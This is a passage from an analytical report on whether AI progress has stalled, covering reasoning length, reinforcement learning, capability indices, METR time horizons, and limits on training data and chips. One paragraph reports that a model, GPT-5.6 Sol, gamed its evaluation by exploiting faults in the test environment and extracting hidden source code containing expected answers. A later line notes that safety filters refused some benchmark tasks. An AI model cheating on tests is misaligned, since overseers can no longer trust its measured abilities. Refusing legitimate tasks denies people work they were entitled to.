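| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

On GPQA, accuracy peaked at 55.6 percent with 10,000 tokens. On a third test, of problems graded by difficulty, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. Sometimes the model found the right answer, reconsidered it and settled on a wrong one.

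The flattening is clear, but the decline is less certain. A drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem, and even the GPQA decline is only about five questions. The paper's counts of answers that changed from right to wrong are also inconsistent. Each count supposedly covers every change from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so the count from 1,000 tokens should be at least as large as the count from 12,000, but the paper reports 31 from 1,000 and 79 from 12,000.

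Other work does support a decline in accuracy when reasoning runs long. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites five studies in which accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Stopping early saves tokens in both cases and also improves accuracy in the second.

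The peak depends on the model and the task, and newer models can use far more tokens. On AISI's private cybersecurity tasks, success kept rising with budgets of up to tens of millions of tokens, and newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These agents use tokens to run tools and read the results, which can correct mistakes that further reasoning would only repeat, so their budgets aren't comparable with 12,000 tokens of uninterrupted reasoning.

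A smooth average can hide sudden changes in success on individual tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that success on a given task tends to rise within a fairly narrow range of token budgets. The average climbs steadily because that range differs from task to task. The study also found that it was hard to predict which new tasks the next model could solve.

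### Reliability and reach

RL can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, or it can let the model solve new ones. Researchers try to distinguish these effects by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt, and pass@N is the share of problems the model solves at least once in N attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@1024 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. Given 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After RL, it solves one of them 60 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 1 percent to 30 percent, while its pass@1024 has fallen from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent.

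Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on several mathematics tests, where RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. On a set of programming contests, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics and code changed pass@1024 in opposite directions. So RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

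The researchers also compared the solution methods each model used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question. After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7 percent of its answers used a method that the original model hadn't used on that question. This doesn't prove that RL produced new methods, because a method that the original model uses 2 percent of the time has a nearly three in four chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

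Chess allows a cleaner test, because researchers can compute the probability a model gives every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose throughout, while the success rate within 16 attempts (pass@16) hardly changed in the larger models.

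Developers report more encouraging results. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), pass@1 and pass@16 rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy improved on tasks outside the training set. But the pass@16 result is for the training problems, and 16 attempts are too few to detect the losses that Cheng and colleagues saw at 1,024 attempts.

Microsoft likewise reports steady gains over thousands of steps, with a final score of 97 percent on AIME 2025. The curve joins several runs. When training collapsed, or a better pretrained model became available, the engineers trained a fresh copy on about a million successful answers from the earlier run and continued from there. Later steps also allowed much longer answers, which could take far more compute, so gains per step overstate gains per unit of compute.

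These reports are good evidence that RL kept working in 2026, but they don't contradict Ord's argument. He also assumes that each multiplication of compute brings a steady gain, and he objects to how much compute those gains require. Better recipes, longer answers and larger models can raise the best one-attempt score that RL reaches. Evidence that more RL alone widens the range of solvable problems is mixed, and it is strongest on tasks where the original model rarely succeeded.

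### Why these results reveal little about pretraining

Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and found that models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Fourteen checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget, from 5 to 32 percent for a 20-million-parameter chess model, so most of the compute still went to pretraining.

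MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, similarly found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models trained with more compute scored higher at every reasoning budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as much reasoning to reach the same score.

RL and longer reasoning therefore seem to build on pretraining more than they replace it. But these results don't test whether pretraining has hit a wall at the largest scale. Shen and colleagues' biggest chess pretraining run used about a 600,000th of the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, and Khatri and colleagues started from finished pretrained models. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining compute had "stalled out", but this is a premise of his analysis, and his charts contain no pretraining runs.

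The shift of spending toward RL isn't evidence of a wall either. If pretraining costs $100 million and RL costs $1 million, increasing RL tenfold costs another $9 million, while increasing pretraining tenfold costs another $900 million. A developer would try the RL first even if pretraining still followed its scaling curve, so a shift of compute like the one OpenAI made with GPT-5 is compatible with either good or poor returns from pretraining.

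## What released models since 2023 show about returns to scale

Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and they publish little about them, so outsiders have to judge from released models whether scaling up still improves models at that size. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the two best-known overall measures rose faster after 2024 than before, so progress in general hasn't stalled. It is harder to tell how much of that progress came from larger pretraining runs, because companies changed their data, training methods and architectures at the same time.

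### GPT-4.5 and the smaller model that replaced it

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pretraining it with far more compute than GPT-4. Many people found it disappointing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI. He believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

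GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, though it probably used less training compute. No earlier GPT model had used less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training, the stages that come after pretraining. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million of pretraining, with the same amount of post-training.

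OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and good training problems take time to collect. With Anthropic's models beating OpenAI's at programming, Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research computing probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

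This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it explains the choice without assuming that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 still supports the sceptics' case as evidence of a temporary cost wall, because extra pretraining was a worse investment than the alternatives in early 2025. Outsiders don't have its loss curve, so they can't tell whether the model also missed its predicted loss.

### How a gap between large runs can look like a wall

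GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue OpenAI's pattern of hundredfold increases, according to Transformer. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have occupied about half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve its customers and run experiments.

A hundredfold increase in training compute every two years requires tenfold growth each year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. A model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute was therefore not due until early 2026, even without delays.

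Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points to some score, and that a company increases compute a hundredfold now and again in three years. Its score jumps by 20 points, stays flat for three years and jumps by 20 again. Someone who looks in the second year sees no gain from pretraining, although the return on each tenfold increase hasn't changed. Actual scores kept rising between the large increases in pretraining compute because of post-training and better data, which made it easy to credit those methods and dismiss pretraining.

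A real wall could also explain the gap, if companies held back because their large runs were failing, as press reports claimed in late 2024. Only the results of later large runs can distinguish between the two explanations. Results from the few very large models of 2025 supported the sceptics. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while Llama 4 Behemoth used more and didn't clearly beat its competitors. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used even more and wasn't much better than GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", whereas other companies had worked harder on their methods.

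### One score from many benchmarks

To compare models over several years, researchers need a measure that survives the tests it is made from. GPT-4 and GPT-6 can't usefully take the same exam, because any exam that is hard enough for GPT-6 would have left GPT-4 near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

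expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 69 percent on WeirdML and 89 percent on ARC-AGI.

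The software estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope together, so no one has to decide by hand which tests are hard. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to get a rating.

The table doesn't show the pattern we would expect if models had stopped improving, or if benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish the best ones. If models had stopped improving, each new release would score about the same as the last, even on benchmarks with plenty of room for a better score. The best models would all score near 100 percent if the benchmarks were too easy, and their estimated capabilities would become very uncertain. The first seven scores come from Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, and the last two from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch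 Brief*. All the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and it labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | 153 |
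| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 169 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | – | 166 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI's score rose by 24 points in 29 months, or about 10 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose by 19 points in 13 months, or about 17 a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the growth of the best score sped up by 90 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with Astra at 169 in October. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

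Small differences between models' scores mean little. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the software fits all the data jointly, so a new benchmark can change the scores of old models. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee analyzed its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 in October. Even with the lower figure, OpenAI's models gained about 15 points a year after GPT-5, which is faster than before GPT-5.

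### Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Google presented Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as a large gain from pretraining. It scored 6.7 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, released five months earlier, and put Google ahead of OpenAI until GPT-5.2 matched it within a month. If Google's account is right, the model is evidence that pretraining could still produce big improvements after GPT-4.5. It is weaker evidence of a return to scale, because the gain may have come from better text or a better recipe rather than more compute, and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for either Gemini model.

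Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the jump using a version of the ECI that Anthropic calculated from public and internal benchmarks. The article's scores, read by eye from the chart, are about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and about 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

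Anthropic fitted the trend as two straight lines that meet at a chosen model, and the estimated speedup depends heavily on which model is chosen. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends almost entirely on one model over two months, so it describes that jump but is weak evidence of how fast later models would improve.

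Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI models, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It withheld the details as commercially sensitive, and it didn't disclose the model's training compute. The often-cited figure of about 10^27 FLOP is a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on Anthropic's total computing power. Forecasting AI Futures points out that a run of this size would be roughly on the long-term trend in training compute.

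Some indirect evidence suggests that size mattered. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. The larger size could explain this pattern, but so could a new training method that Anthropic hadn't yet applied to Opus. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks may also have made the jump look larger. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, which Mantell and Stewart report, Mythos Preview scored 165, only three points more than GPT-5.5, which came out the same month.

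Mythos Preview is still the best single case for the view that 2025 was a pause. A company apparently trained a much larger model after a two-year gap, and the model was much better. But the case lacks a comparison with a smaller model trained by the same methods on the same data.

### Tasks that take people a week

The evaluation organization METR measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. The 50 percent time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 percent version, which is always shorter. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the procedure:

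1. Human experts work on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the horizon.

A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks in this set that take an expert five hours. The model doesn't necessarily work for five hours itself, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time.

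The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a work week, and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

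A stall would be easy to see on this measure. In November 2025 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The table shows what the best model's horizon would have been by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, at different growth rates.

| Growth after November 2025 | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 13 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 31 hours |
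| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

Scores on the ECI imply a similar gain. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 more points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. Astra scored 19 points more than Opus 4.5, which implies nearly four doublings, from 5 hours to about 70. That is more than METR found, but much closer to METR's result than to a stall.

Several forecasts can now be checked against these results. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she withdrew the forecast as too low. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large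 share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year, so no slowdown had appeared by November, though the forecast also covers 2027.

Forecasts of a much steeper rise failed too. After Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures described a scenario in which the horizon started at an estimated 87 hours and doubled every month, though the article didn't present this as likely. At that rate, the horizon would have been about 2,800 hours by September. The April jump was therefore either a one-time gain or smaller than it looked.

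These figures are less precise than they appear. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model completed nearly all the tasks in the set. The November version adds harder tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

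Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the test environment, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. These problems make the exact doubling time uncertain. But it would take an error of about eightfold to hide a complete stall since November 2025, and the stall would also have to be absent from the ECI by coincidence.

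### Why better models don't prove that scale works

In the ECI table, compute is a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 20 points higher. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored about 3 points lower, although the error intervals overlap. OpenAI's training compute grew only about threefold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so better methods and data must have produced most of the 24-point gain. Compute may still matter a great deal when other things are equal, but they weren't equal across these models. The table also leaves out some compute. Epoch AI notes that when a small model learns from text generated by a larger one, it isn't obvious whether the larger model's training should count too.

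The timing of the acceleration raises a similar difficulty. Epoch AI observes that both measures sped up in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Training compute for the best models was growing slowly in those years. Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than usual, but that even training runs much bigger than GPT-4's hadn't produced very large jumps. The acceleration is strong evidence against a general wall but almost no evidence about returns to pretraining.

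OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." Epoch AI had predicted that pretraining would be on the list, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the gain came from each. AI systems now also contribute to the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speedup came from AI. If that is right, models could improve faster even if a larger training run brought no more improvement than it used to.

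Saturated benchmarks cause errors in the other direction, because they can make progress seem to stop. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, so no later model can beat it there by more than 2 percentage points. When test makers respond with harder questions, scores drop. GPT-5.6 Sol had 59 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026 and GPT-6 Astra had 53 in September, but the firm had revised the index in between. On the revised version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra 6 points ahead of Sol.

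The test setup can also affect scores as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. When it launched earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent with OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Both scores are far higher than those at launch, but the 37-point difference between them comes from the setup rather than from training.

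Companies also choose which models the public sees. A company can quietly abandon a large model that disappoints, or give it a less ambitious name. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5. The public record may therefore be missing failures that would count against scale. It is also missing some successes, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never made generally available. Developers may also report only their best benchmark scores. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it can't include a model that no outsider has been able to test.

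### Are the gains narrow?

Sceptics can accept these scores and still argue that the gains are confined to tasks a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and benchmarks consist largely of them. Models could therefore keep setting records even if their usefulness for most kinds of work had hit a wall.

METR's November update partly supports this. METR asked models to design new evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved at designing evaluations, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks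 of this kind, so it can't yet estimate how fast models are improving at them.

In a similar test, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave leading models realistic assignments based on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about the same background as a new employee and one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65 percent of the grading criteria. They did best at programming and data analysis and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. When Hong repeated the test with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

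The writer and investor Ramez Naam makes the strongest numerical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their employees gave to models. At a success rate of 80 percent, he estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart.

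The ratios compare real work with an extrapolation from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The 16 minutes also isn't directly comparable with the headline figure of a work week, which is for 50 percent success. If errors were independent, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as the 50 percent one. But these points don't fully explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Naam's data are good evidence that METR's horizon greatly overstates how long models can work reliably in an ordinary office. They are weaker evidence that gains from scale have hit a wall, because even the internal horizons are still growing.

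The newest results make it hard to maintain that gains are confined to programming and mathematics. On November 1, 2026, SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields including law, finance, chip design and biology. The best model at the time, Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent. Less than four weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reported 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2 and 10.9 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Some models lost points because their safety filters refused tasks. Like programming and mathematics problems, though, GDPx tasks have answers that someone can grade. Scores are still below 20 percent, so the benchmark has plenty of room to show a stall if one comes.

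Games give another check, because planning over a long game is different from answering exam questions. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 percent of runs, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players. The models might have learned the game from years of online discussion, so Epoch AI also tested its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's.

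### Do they cost too much?

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' index, 65, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, adds that the model wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. He considers it suitable for work that can run overnight, but not for anything that needs a quick reply. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

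The cost of any given level of performance falls quickly, so the sceptics have a good case that the last few points are too expensive for most buyers only if the best available score is all that counts. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the index in September. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched it at about 15 percent of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than its predecessor, and OpenAI charged 20 percent less per token for it. Prices for a fixed level of performance are falling faster than they did for any earlier transformative technology, according to an Epoch AI report that Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief*.

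Both observations can be true because they concern different tasks. A company with an easy task pays less every few months and has little reason to buy the newest model. If only the newest model can solve a company's problem, the company pays a high price, but that price may be low compared with the cost of a team of experts. Kan and colleagues, discussing their benchmark, likewise say that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. The market for each further improvement may therefore shrink even while the models keep getting better, and different uses would hit a cost wall at different times.

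Falling prices for users also don't show how much the developer must spend on the next improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. The scaling laws imply the same for pretraining. Two years of rising scores are consistent with this, because spending also rose steeply.

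## Whether data, chips and money can keep growing

Even if larger training runs would still bring the predicted gains, a shortage of data, chips or money could keep developers from carrying them out. Public text may run short within a few years, though better training methods could make it last longer. The limit on spending is harder to get around, because spending can't keep growing fourfold a year much beyond 2029 unless AI makes the whole economy grow far faster.

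### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), published by Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The figure counts only text good enough for training and allows for using the same text several times, so the number of distinct tokens is smaller.

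Companies rarely disclose how much text their leading models use. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. It more than doubled its training data for Llama 4, though some of what it added was images and video. The Llama 4 total is about a tenth of the estimated stock.

Using ten times as much text in a balanced run takes about a hundred times the compute, because the number of parameters grows too. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that hundredfold increase 2.9 years after Llama 4, in early 2028. The low end of the interval moves the date to autumn 2026, and the high end moves it to 2029. Villalobos and colleagues gave a range of 2026 to 2032, or earlier if developers train models on unusually large amounts of text for their size. New writing won't change these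 dates much, because the supply of text grows far more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites yearly growth of 3 percent for web text and fourfold for pretraining compute.

### What another pass is worth

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula that came out of that work:

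effective tokens = U × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−k/r)))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, k the number of passes after the first, and r a fitted constant. Each further pass adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds U × (1 + r). In practice, too much repetition causes overfitting, in which the model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula doesn't account for this, because under it extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which overfitting happened.

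In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated training text for models with 23 to 361 million parameters, using up to 16 passes over the same data. The second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. Over eight passes, the average value of the repeated tokens was zero or less in short training runs (5 tokens per parameter) and about 65 percent of the value of fresh text in long ones (300 tokens per parameter).

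They also compared each repeated run with one that used the same number of tokens, all fresh. The extra loss from repetition closely followed

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

for R passes over U distinct tokens by a model with N parameters. The table applies this to a model with five distinct tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong measured loss in bits per byte, and the last column converts it to the per-token loss used elsewhere, assuming 4.4 bytes per token.

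| Passes | Tokens processed per parameter | Extra loss, bits per byte | Extra loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.029 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 80 | 0.066 | 0.20 |

Training on the same data more than once can still beat a single pass, because the extra training can help more than the overfitting hurts. With a billion distinct tokens, a 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and a 2-billion-parameter model after about 4. When the amount of text grew along with the model, the best number of passes over web text stayed near 4 at every model size. Twelve passes were still better than one for web text but clearly worse for code. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of spacing out the repeats, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

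A developer who ignores overfitting can make a model worse by training it with more compute. Lovelace and colleagues limited themselves to 500 million distinct tokens and trained the models that different formulas recommended. Under the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, doubling the compute from 10^19 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP raised the perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44. Their own formula adds a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. It recommended a model three times as large, trained for 3 passes instead of 10, and the perplexity fell from 18.48 to 17.73. Someone who saw only the first pair of results might have concluded that the transformer had stopped improving with scale.

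### Little text and plenty of compute

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from only 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. They used a standard transformer and changed only the training. With the usual settings, the best loss was 3.75, and more passes over the data or more parameters eventually made the loss worse.

They first changed weight decay, a setting that discourages memorization by repeatedly shrinking the parameters toward zero. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that limit. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, but five models with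 1.4 billion parameters each matched the usual method given 3.75 times as much text.

If a fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would delay the shortage by about two years, because five times the effective text supports about 25 times the compute. Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but Llama 3 was trained on almost ten thousand times as many. In a test closer to practice, Kim and colleagues continued training a finished 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models combined averaged 40.6 percent on mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens in the dataset.

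Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. Chai and Xiong used none, so their figures probably overstate how much repetition harms a well-tuned model.

### Text written by models

Developers can also train on synthetic data, or text written by a model. The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Kim and colleagues cite several papers that found such damage, including a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues.

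Their own experiment went better because they mixed the synthetic text with the original text. A single model with 300 million parameters had reached a loss of 3.57. They had eight such models generate text together and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, close to the 3.32 of the eight models combined, and it needed an eighth of the compute to run. Even with synthetic text from a single model, a new model of the same size reached about 3.43.

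The new model can't have learned facts that were missing from the original text, so it must have learned more from what was there. Synthetic text can therefore stretch a supply of human text but can't fully replace it, unless something outside the model supplies new information, such as a program that checks solutions in reinforcement learning.

HRM-Text is a more ambitious example, a billion-parameter model that its developers trained on 40 billion synthetic and real tokens for about $1,500. Chen and colleagues report that it competes with open models two to seven times its size on reasoning tests. But it has an unusual architecture and learned from pairs of instructions and answers instead of ordinary text, so nobody can tell how much the synthetic text contributed. None of this evidence comes from a model near the largest scale.

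### Chips and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

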